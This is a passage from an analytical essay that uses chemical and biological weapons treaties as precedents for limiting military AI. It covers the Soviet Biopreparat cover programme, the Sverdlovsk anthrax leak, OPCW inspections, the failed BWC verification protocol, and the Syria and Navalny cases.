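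If states instead counted the computing power on which an army runs its models, they still couldn't separate one purpose from another. Computing power is a physical quantity that limits how many tasks the models can perform at once, but an army might need more of it to plan its supplies and translate documents, which the clause would presumably permit, than to pick out a few hundred targets. The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals works because nobody has a peaceful need for large amounts of them. Civilian demand for computing power is enormous, so knowing the military's share would be about as informative as finding a few extra tonnes of chlorine in an industry that makes 55 million.

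The gap in paragraph 2(c) is the hardest part to fill. In the CWC, the corresponding words refer to toxicity. There are at least three candidates for AI:

- **No military work at all.** The drafters could delete (c), so that armed forces had to give up AI even for payroll and translation, except where they could call it protection. This is the only version that would make AI civilian, and it would be far stricter than either convention.
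- **Military work that does not depend on AI to select or attack targets.** This is close to what campaigners against autonomous weapons want. It would leave armies free to use AI for maintenance, logistics and medicine, but intelligence would cause trouble. If a model translates an intercepted message that gives away the position of a headquarters, and an officer then orders a strike on it, the drafters would have to decide whether the strike depended on AI to select the target.
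- **Military work that leaves every decision to kill with a person.** Here the translation would be lawful, and so would software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. The rule would then turn on how carefully the officer checked the recommendation, which is no easier to observe than intent.

The second and third versions also reverse the logic of the original rule. The CWC prohibits every toxic chemical by default and lists what is allowed, so it could cover Novichoks and molecules that no chemist had imagined. Because so many military uses of AI are acceptable, the drafters of an AI treaty would in effect have to permit everything by default and list the few uses they wanted to forbid. States might well agree to such a list, as the proposals for separating only some military uses assume. But any dangerous new military use that the drafters hadn't thought of would be legal until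 states amended the treaty.

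## Biopreparat and the limits of a ban without inspection

A ban based on purpose works only if governments are honest about their purposes or expect others to catch them lying. While the Soviet Union belonged to the BWC, it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. For most of two decades, nobody outside the country could prove it.

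### What the negotiators left out

The BWC began as a British proposal that was stricter than the treaty states eventually signed. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on biological weapons research and its provision for on-site verification.

Losing the on-site checks was more serious than losing the ban on research. The ban would probably have made little difference by itself, because a weapons laboratory could still have called its work defensive.

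Leitenberg reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971 because the documents are still secret. On either date, Soviet leaders had chosen to expand the programme before they signed the treaty, so they did not join in good faith.

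Soviet leaders could have chosen otherwise, since their biological weapons programme, begun in 1928, was stagnating by the late 1960s. Zilinskas writes that most of the defence ministry's top officials thought nuclear weapons far superior, and one of the programme's scientists later claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas also wrote the standard history of the programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of that book, notes that they interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people. Most of the scientists came from the civilian side, so outsiders know much more about Biopreparat than about the military institutes or the generals who gave the orders.

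### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

According to Leitenberg, the expanded programme had four main parts. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each had one, and the fourth was Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

Theriot, in a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the whole programme's staff at 65,000, including engineers and support workers. Estimates for Biopreparat alone range from 30,000 to 40,000. By 1988 Biopreparat had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities, nearly as many facilities as Leitenberg counts for the entire weapons programme. The two counts are most likely so close because many of Biopreparat's facilities were by then making ordinary medicines.

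According to Zilinskas, a secret 1971 decree ordered Biopreparat's creation. The agency that ran the Soviet microbiological industry formally established the organisation by order in April 1974. That year the government also issued a decree on using biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave scientists a legitimate reason to do much of the same research.

Biopreparat's cover story, or "legend" as Soviet officials called it, was a good one because most of it was true. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make pharmaceuticals, dietary supplements and protein. Biopreparat joined that industry and by the late 1980s controlled domestic production of vaccines and antibiotics. Kanatzhan Alibekov, its first deputy director, dealt with Western drug companies while helping to run the weapons work. But Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate of the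 General Staff, which was in charge of biological weapons, and its directors were generals and colonels officially in the reserves.

The government also gave weapons work to institutions that had existed for decades. Zilinskas's *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* describes a national public health network that protected the country from dangerous diseases. The network took the lead in defence against biological attack in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was also doing tasks for the offensive programme. It remained a public health service throughout, so a visitor could have correctly identified it as one without learning of the weapons work.

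Officials divided knowledge of the programme into layers. A special clearance, which very few people held at first, covered the programme as a whole. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Zilinskas explains that biological weapons had a higher classification than nuclear ones because nuclear weapons were legal. Scientists in the secret laboratories knew roughly what they were working on, and the KGB told them in briefings that the Americans were doing the same.

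The third element of the cover was spare capacity. Since the late 1950s, Soviet planners had been building factories that made civilian products in peacetime and could switch to weapons in an emergency. Biopreparat took over two of them in 1974. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants and estimates that they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order.

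These factories evaded the part of the general-purpose criterion that is easiest to check, which is quantity. The Soviet Union did keep some stocks of agents, but it didn't need a huge arsenal in peacetime if it could make one quickly, so a suspicious quantity would have appeared only shortly before a war.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. An area of the city known as Compound 19 housed a military institute whose main function was to mass-produce agents for weapons. The institute belonged to the defence ministry, not to Biopreparat.

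Rumours reached the West that October through an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Meselson, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, credits a Russian-language magazine in the same city with the first report to get the place and time right, in January 1980. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, use declassified documents to describe how American analysts then went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. The analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

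The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because anthrax was endemic to the area. In March 1980 the news agency TASS published an article, "A Germ of Lying", accusing the United States of inventing the story to speed up the arms race. American intelligence agencies concluded that an accident had released spores into the air. They thought some of the later victims had caught the disease from meat, because the deaths continued for nearly two months.

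The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. The reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors and contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, so he doubted that the sources were reliable. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and investigations involving Meselson found that charge unsubstantiated. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. He repeated this view to the Senate the next year.

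Meselson finally got into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his team returned in August 1993. They interviewed the victims' relatives and collected documents that officials had failed to confiscate. Two local pathologists who had taken part in the 1979 autopsies had preserved material from the bodies. The team re-examined it with them and found the kind of damage that inhaled anthrax causes.

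The most important evidence was a map of the victims' locations. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, and the zone ran parallel to the northerly wind that had been blowing shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern, and the team concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the military facility. Meselson told The Moscow Times that this was "definitive proof."

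The American analysts were right that there had been an accident, but probably wrong that contaminated meat had caused some of the deaths. Researchers rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling anthrax, so a single release could explain all the deaths.

The map of victims left one disagreement unresolved, over how much anthrax had been released. Meselson and his colleagues estimated a tiny amount, small enough to have come from defensive research, which the BWC allows. American intelligence analysts and a veteran of the American weapons programme thought it must have been far larger. Alibekov, who knew the Soviet programme from the inside, said Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. They were in effect arguing about the BWC's quantity test fifteen years after the event, using a map of victims because they had no inventory.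 Alibekov's account is the more convincing on this point, since the map shows where the anthrax came from but little about what else was in the building.

Meselson knew more about biological weapons than almost any other outsider and had as strong an interest as anyone in making the BWC work. Yet he found the Soviet explanation plausible for about a decade because he had no way to visit the site. His mistake also shows how false accusations help a country that violates the treaty. The Soviet Union had been fabricating charges of American germ warfare since 1949, and the evidence had not supported the American charge about yellow rain, so sensible people had reason to doubt the United States when it made a true accusation.

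The scandal didn't end the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, later said that the head of the KGB had asked the defence minister to scrap the plant, and that the military moved the work to another region. A new factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, replaced the lost production. It belonged to Biopreparat, so the Soviet Union responded to an accident at a military site by shifting production to a nominally civilian one.

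### Defectors and denials

Western governments learned the true size of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its major institutes, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to October and Zilinskas to March. American intelligence on the programme had been "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s, according to the 2012 history quoted by FAS.

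The United States and Britain formally asked the Soviet government in March 1990 to close the programme. Leitenberg reports that their leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing it since November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems". Early proposals were to destroy the stocks and keep everything else, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence and preserved the ability to start again.

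Gorbachev let American and British experts tour four sites in 1991. They met with denials and evasions, and found spotless production tanks and laboratories without equipment. Their hosts had had time to prepare, and no treaty entitled the experts to return or to see anything else.

Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George H. W. Bush in February that the American accusations were true, and said so publicly in May: "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He promised to end the programme and issued a decree in April committing Russia to the BWC. Leitenberg writes scornfully that Yeltsin seemed to think he could abolish the programme by decree and left the officials who had run it in their jobs.

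More defectors came forward, and the United States and Britain concluded that the work was continuing. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to open its military biological facilities to visits. The three governments then had to negotiate the details, and Russian negotiators dragged out the talks from 1993 until the talks ended for good in 1996.

American and European governments paid to convert the programme's civilian sites, which belonged to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and this gave them access. Leitenberg says this gave assurance that the sites were doing legitimate research and business. So outsiders eventually verified Biopreparat, which had served as a front, but they never got into the three main military laboratories behind it.

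Those laboratories are still closed. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, and since Vladimir Putin took power it has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department (2025) finds that Russia now has an offensive programme, in breach of Articles I and II of the BWC, and that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled". It cites multi-million-dollar renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses for weapons. It also complains that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the annual declarations that BWC members are supposed to exchange.

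A renovation is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since any biodefence institute needs repairs. The public version of the report does not show what else the finding is based on. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in their history, writing that Russia might retain parts of an offensive programme, but that since outsiders don't know what has happened in the three laboratories since 1992, "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared."

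A death in Siberia in autumn 2026 showed how little outsiders can check even now. Daria Shipilova, who worked at one of the anti-plague institutes, died after developing pneumonia. Officials at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts, then denied that there had been a laboratory accident (Young, 2026, *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*). Other governments could do little except ask for information. The State Department sent Moscow an official request, and the World Health Organization also asked for answers (Knox, 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). By 27 October the authorities still hadn't said what killed her (Young, 2026, *Russia's plague lab mystery*). Nothing published suggests weapons work, and researchers who study plague sometimes catch it.

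### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Leitenberg and Zilinskas admit they could not determine why the Soviet government wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against, but the evidence supports some explanations better than others.

One of the two men Zilinskas emphasises is Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented chemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories had driven genetics out of Soviet science until the mid-1960s. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and Zilinskas argues that he got it by "playing the military card". In a quotation that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was their most influential patron,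 and several thought he had no personal interest in the weapons. If they were right, Biopreparat's civilian work was more than a way to hide the weapons from foreigners, because the promise of weapons was also a way to fund civilian science.

The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought it useless. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and mostly left them to the defence ministry. The General Staff wanted to match any new technology the Americans might adopt.

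Soviet officials also distrusted President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons. A Soviet delegation visited the former American facilities in August 1972, and its leader, the health minister, complained about the "superficiality" of the tour. Soviet scientists heard, incorrectly, that the Americans had merely moved their programme into universities and private companies, which was close to what the Soviet Union was doing with its own programme.

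American disinformation may have fed that distrust. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this in early 1971. The operation ended by the middle of that year, before the date Leitenberg gives for the Soviet decision.

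Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, but reports of the book and Leitenberg's later testimony seem to differ on how much it mattered.

| Account | Effect of the disinformation |
|---|---|
| Bangor Daily News, reporting on the 2012 book | It "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme |
| FAS, reviewing the same book | It may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped |
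| Leitenberg, testifying in 2014 | It did not affect the decision to violate the BWC |

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the disinformation could have led Soviet officials to make more anthrax without causing them to cheat in the first place. Leitenberg's evidence for his conclusion is reasonable but incomplete. He relies on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the operation. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The better argument against a large effect is that the Soviet programme was already more than forty years old and had powerful supporters with their own reasons to expand it. Zilinskas doesn't include the disinformation among the six factors he thinks explain the decision.

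He does include the programme's good chance of staying secret as a factor. Inspection might have mattered most here, because it would have raised the risk of getting caught. It might also have weakened Smirnov's argument, since Soviet inspectors could have seen that the American plants had closed. It would not have changed Ovchinnikov's need for money. The Soviet government had refused on-site inspection, so the alternative to the BWC in 1972 may have been no treaty.

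### What each side can take from the Soviet case

The Soviet case is evidence against relying on stigma alone to keep AI civilian. The Soviet Union signed, ratified and publicly championed a ban that it was breaking. Tegmark argued that even a 1 per cent chance of exposure would usually deter a large nuclear-armed state. The Soviet Union was such a state, yet it continued its weapons programme after Sverdlovsk had made the accusation famous. When Pasechnik supplied far better evidence, its leaders lied for another two years. Western leaders had many other issues to settle with Gorbachev at the time, including German reunification, and a treaty that depends on embarrassment will often have to compete with such priorities.

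The norm still had some effect. The Soviet government had to hide its weapons, and a hidden arsenal can't deter anyone. Western governments could cite the violation when they demanded that the programme close, and Yeltsin could admit to it. These effects count against Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that no treaty might have been better than this one. Without the BWC, the same programme would have been legal and probably larger, and Biopreparat's conversion to civilian work would have been harder to ask for.

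The main evidence on the other side is the restraint of other countries. Nearly every country has biologists, and most that could have built these weapons apparently didn't. Of the 189 parties to the BWC, the State Department's report accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes and raises concerns about China and Iran. This count is a minimum, since American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme for years. Even so, the enormous Soviet violation did not lead to a general return to biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that the Soviet effort "added nothing to the country's security", which may partly explain why nobody hurried to copy it.

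A hidden lead in AI could be worth far more to its owner than a hidden biological weapons program, and Vaynman and Volpe admit that their cartel could not survive if secret cheating were that valuable. The fact that most other states kept the ban would then be little comfort.

### A civilian front for AI

The biological precedent is attractive partly because some proposals call for a state-run AI project with a civilian mission. Biopreparat was also such a project. The descriptions below of how a government might apply its methods to AI are inferences from the Soviet case.

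| In Biopreparat | In an AI project | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Real vaccines and antibiotics | A model that hospitals, schools and companies really use | Very little, because the product is genuine |
| Secret control by the General Staff | Defence officials who choose some of the research and appoint key managers | Budgets, careers and reporting lines |
| Clearances that kept most staff ignorant | A small team that adapts the model for the armed forces | Closed offices and networks, which a company might also use against thieves |
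| Factories ready to switch to weapons | Data centres that the armed forces can take over in a crisis | Contracts or emergency laws, if the government publishes them |

A civilian front for military AI would be easier to maintain than Biopreparat was. Soviet scientists had to do separate, dangerous weapons work in special buildings and at an island test site. A general-purpose model needs most of the same training whether its user is a doctor or an intelligence officer, so the civilian staff could build nearly the whole system without anyone lying to them. The secret part might consist of some further training on military data and a connection to military systems. That could involve a few dozen people, each a potential defector, compared with Biopreparat's tens of thousands.

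Outsiders learned about the Soviet programme mainly from defectors and a deadly accident in Sverdlovsk. An AI project is unlikely to produce such visible evidence. A model that fails in testing may leave no trace outside the building, and if it fails in combat, investigators may blame the operator.

A civilian front for military AI would have its own weaknesses. Large data centres are hard to hide, even if their purpose isn't visible. AI researchers change employers and countries far more freely than Soviet biologists could, and they talk to one another. A government could stop them from leaving the country and restrict what they publish, but this would look odd in a project that claimed to be open and civilian.

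The Soviet case suggests checking who controls a project before checking what it produces. Biopreparat did make medicines, so inspecting them would have revealed much less than learning that its director was a general and that its orders came from the General Staff. Those who want a civilian AI project could therefore require it to publish its funding, its senior appointments and every agreement that gives the armed forces access. They could also protect employees who report secret work to people outside the country. This would make disclosures like Pasechnik's more likely, though no agreement could guarantee them. A determined government would falsify some of the published information, as the Soviet government did, but it would have to keep more lies consistent.

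None of these measures would catch a government that has no secret programme yet but keeps the option of starting one. The State Department describes Iran in roughly this way, saying that it can turn legitimate research on public health and biodefence into a capability to produce weapons "upon leadership demand", and that nobody knows whether its leaders have ordered scientists to preserve that ability. In biology this is suspicious enough to put a country in an annual report, but any government that owns a capable general-purpose model is in the same position with AI, whatever it intends.

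## Why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not

The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection when states negotiated the BWC, but accepted it for chemical weapons fifteen years later. In August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Moscow would agree to mandatory inspections of its chemical sites at short notice. It made this offer while still hiding the biological weapons work at Biopreparat.

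The United States had been asking for such inspections since 1984. When the Soviets agreed, American officials began to worry about their own secrets, and the negotiators spent much of the next five years deciding how much inspectors could see.

### Declarations and routine inspections

CWC verification begins with declarations. Within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for a state, that state must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Every year it also declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. According to the OPCW fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections*, inspectors then check whether a member's activities fit both its declarations and the treaty's aims. The three types are routine inspections, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use.

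For civilian plants, the rules depend on the Schedule.

| What the plant handles | When the state must declare it | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Almost any production | Regular, as often as the risk warrants |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Above 1 tonne a year, or much less for the most toxic | 48 hours' notice, normally up to 96 hours on site |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Above 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, normally up to 24 hours on site |
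| Most other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, normally up to 24 hours on site |

The thresholds for inspecting a Schedule 2 or 3 plant are higher than those for declaring it, so some declared plants are never inspected. At the others, inspectors hear a briefing, tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and sometimes take samples. They leave a report of their preliminary findings. Guidance for companies from the UK government (2016) includes a template of that report and separate advice for each type of plant.

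The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). By August 2023 it had also carried out 3,455 inspections of chemical weapons sites. Roughly five thousand industrial sites are open to inspection, and the OPCW has usually visited about 240 a year. A typical site could therefore expect a visit about once every twenty years, although inspectors visit riskier sites much more often.

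A clean report from a declared plant is also weak evidence that a country has no chemical weapons, because a government with a secret programme would probably put it somewhere else. But routine inspection makes it harder to hide a programme inside a large civilian industry, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. A government that wanted to keep spare factories ready for war would have to leave them off its declarations or let foreign inspectors in.

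### Destroying the declared stocks

OPCW inspectors have monitored the destruction of weapons much more closely than they monitor industry. They checked stored munitions against each country's declaration, sealed them, and stayed on site while the destruction plants were operating.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members until 2007 to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, took until 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) announced the same day that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. These stockpiles totalled 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW's background paper.

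That is probably the best result any disarmament treaty has produced. But inspectors could measure it only because governments had given them an inventory of what to count. BWC members had nine months to destroy or convert their weapons, but nobody collected an inventory from them, so the Soviet Union could claim to have nothing left without explaining where anything had gone.

### The inspection that no state has requested

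For weapons that a government has not declared, the CWC provides challenge inspections. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The procedure moves quickly by diplomatic standards:

1. The accusing state names the site and explains its concern to the OPCW.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority.
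3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country.
4. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and give them access within 108 hours.
5. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours there, unless both sides agree to extend the visit.

The treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only inspectors whom the OPCW has specially designated for the task to take part in challenge inspections.

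No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the CWC in the treaty's first years but didn't ask for an inspection. It didn't ask for one in Syria either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker, of the environmental group Green Cross, questioned the American-led missile strikes of April 2018. He asked why Washington had not sent inspectors to Syria's chemical sites first if it knew enough about them to bomb them.

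Several things may explain this reluctance. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to justify its choice of site. The accused has four and a half days after the team lands to remove evidence, and if the inspectors find nothing, a country that cheated can claim they cleared it. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes the first one harder to request, because governments would treat it as a grave accusation rather than the ordinary tool the negotiators intended.

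Challenge inspections can deter cheating even though no country has requested one, because a government planning a secret factory must allow for the possibility. It is hard to say how much this matters, since Syria joined the treaty, kept undeclared weapons and never faced a challenge inspection.

### How chemical companies protected their secrets

Chemical companies helped write the rules for inspecting them. Their trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and in September 1989 industry representatives met officials from dozens of countries in Canberra and publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons. Governments also held trial inspections at working plants, where they could see which questions inspectors needed to ask and which threatened a company's business.

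The chemical companies also cooperated out of self-interest. Iraq had bought materials and equipment for its chemical weapons from Western suppliers, which embarrassed the whole industry. Governments responded with export controls, and companies preferred one predictable set of rules to many national ones. Once the treaty existed, they also risked losing sales if their country did not join.

The rules they helped to shape limit what inspectors can see and what they can do with it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a state can reject individual inspectors in advance. Government escorts accompany the team and, according to the guide from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, are responsible for protecting the plant's confidential information. If inspectors take a sample, they can normally analyse it on site with equipment set up to identify only relevant chemicals.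 The company may therefore have to show that its tank contains no nerve agent, but not what it does contain.

In challenge inspections, the host has a broader protection called *managed access*. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit the analysis of samples and choose rooms for inspection at random. If it withholds something relevant to the accusation, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

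These protections work because a chemical inspector often has to answer only a narrow question, such as whether a plant contains a particular substance that it shouldn't. An instrument can test for that substance and show only a yes or no result, which keeps everything else about the plant confidential.

Few questions of that kind exist in biology, since vaccine companies hold dangerous microbes too. A sample can also expose a trade secret, because a rival could grow a company's valuable strain from it. The biotechnology industry therefore had a real difficulty with inspection as well as a commercial interest in opposing it. Vaynman and Volpe contrast its resistance with the chemical companies' support.

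### Ten years of work on a BWC protocol

As a first step towards openness, BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. In 1991 they expanded the forms to cover subjects such as biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. The commitment is political rather than legal, and no inspector checks the answers. Participation has risen, but in a typical recent year only around half of the members have sent a report. A government that sends no report may be hiding something, or its health ministry may have too few staff to fill in the forms.

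In September 1991, members asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group, nicknamed VEREX, examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, sampling and visits. Its 1993 report found that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could increase confidence. Members found this encouraging enough to begin negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995.

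The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete draft in March 2001. It took much of its structure from the CWC:

- States would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, including some high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants.
- A new organisation would send teams to randomly chosen declared sites, mainly to encourage accurate declarations.
- Members could ask for clarification of a doubtful declaration, if necessary through a visit.
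- They could request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of a facility they suspected of breaking the treaty.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft and that no rewording would fix it. His main reasons were that the measures would do little to detect violations, would put biodefence and trade secrets at risk, and could weaken national export controls. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the negotiations never resumed.

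Mahley's first two reasons, that the inspections were too weak and that they were too intrusive, are consistent if any visit thorough enough to expose a weapons programme would also expose a good deal of legitimate work. Vaynman and Volpe later made this overlap the defining feature of their dead zone. The Bush administration also had its own secrets to protect. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed American biodefence projects that included building a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. Officials called this work defensive, but an inspector might have disagreed.

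The American case was weaker in demanding that the protocol reliably find hidden weapons programs. The CWC's routine inspections wouldn't reliably find a hidden arsenal either, and the United States had ratified that treaty in 1997. When states have to sign a declaration and defend it to visitors, a cheating state must at least tell specific lies. Under the draft protocol, Russia would have had to say something about the closed military laboratories that it has left out of its voluntary reports.

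The CWC's negotiators had huge stockpiles to count, an industry that wanted clear rules, and substances that an instrument could identify. The BWC's negotiators had none of these. The CWC's negotiators also finished in 1992, when Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms, an advantage the BWC's negotiators had lost by 2001.

### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria is the hardest test the CWC's inspectors have faced. After it joined in 2013, they verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared and all the declared chemicals removed from the country. They also noticed early on that the declaration was wrong. From 2014, the OPCW identified 26 unresolved issues with it, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

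For more than ten years the inspectors could show that Syria's account of its chemical weapons was inconsistent, but they couldn't find what was missing. Bashar al-Assad's government controlled their access and kept changing its explanations. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but Syria still did not turn over the weapons.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let the inspectors investigate. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, but that the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By late May 2026, its teams had visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and taken samples, including some from decaying buried barrels that contained chemical warfare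 agents.

In May a team searching undeclared sites in northern and central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's head, said the find confirmed that the Assad government had withheld information and tried to mislead his staff. A Syrian official, Katoub, said it was the first time anyone had recovered such munitions before they could be used in crimes against Syrians (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

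Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly. The objection is weak here because Syria's government, which now controls the sites and documents, supports the inspectors' account. That government has an interest in blaming Assad, but that interest wouldn't explain why the OPCW had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014.

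The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction in the country since 2014.

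As of May, 19 of the 26 issues remained open. Syria's army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW. Fighting in the region had forced the inspectors to leave the country for part of the spring.

Inspection in Syria removed most of the known arsenal, documented the government's false statements and gave investigators a list of places to search once they could. The CWC didn't stop Assad's forces from keeping and using some weapons. As with the Soviet biological programme, outsiders learned where those weapons were only after the government that hid them lost power.

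### Russia and the limits of counting stockpiles

In September 2017, OPCW inspectors verified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a Novichok. In 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) says poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death. The version published by the UK foreign ministry (FCDO) adds a concern that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons. In March the German diplomat Nikolaus Korczynski told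 the OPCW that Russia had now poisoned Navalny twice (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026). According to TASS, Russia dismissed these charges as "exotic versions of poisoning" that the West had invented to distract from Ukrainian crimes.

National laboratories in countries that support Ukraine found a toxin that does not occur naturally in Russia in a man who died in Russian state custody. The finding is hard to reconcile with Russia's explanation that he died of natural causes, but Russia would find an OPCW analysis harder to dismiss.

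The five governments used one of the CWC's milder procedures. On 5 March 2026 they asked Russia for clarification through the Executive Council, a request that a state must answer within ten days. Russia's reply reached the other members on 13 March (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)), and France sent a further note in May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). The governments could also have requested a challenge inspection, but they would have needed to know which building to name.

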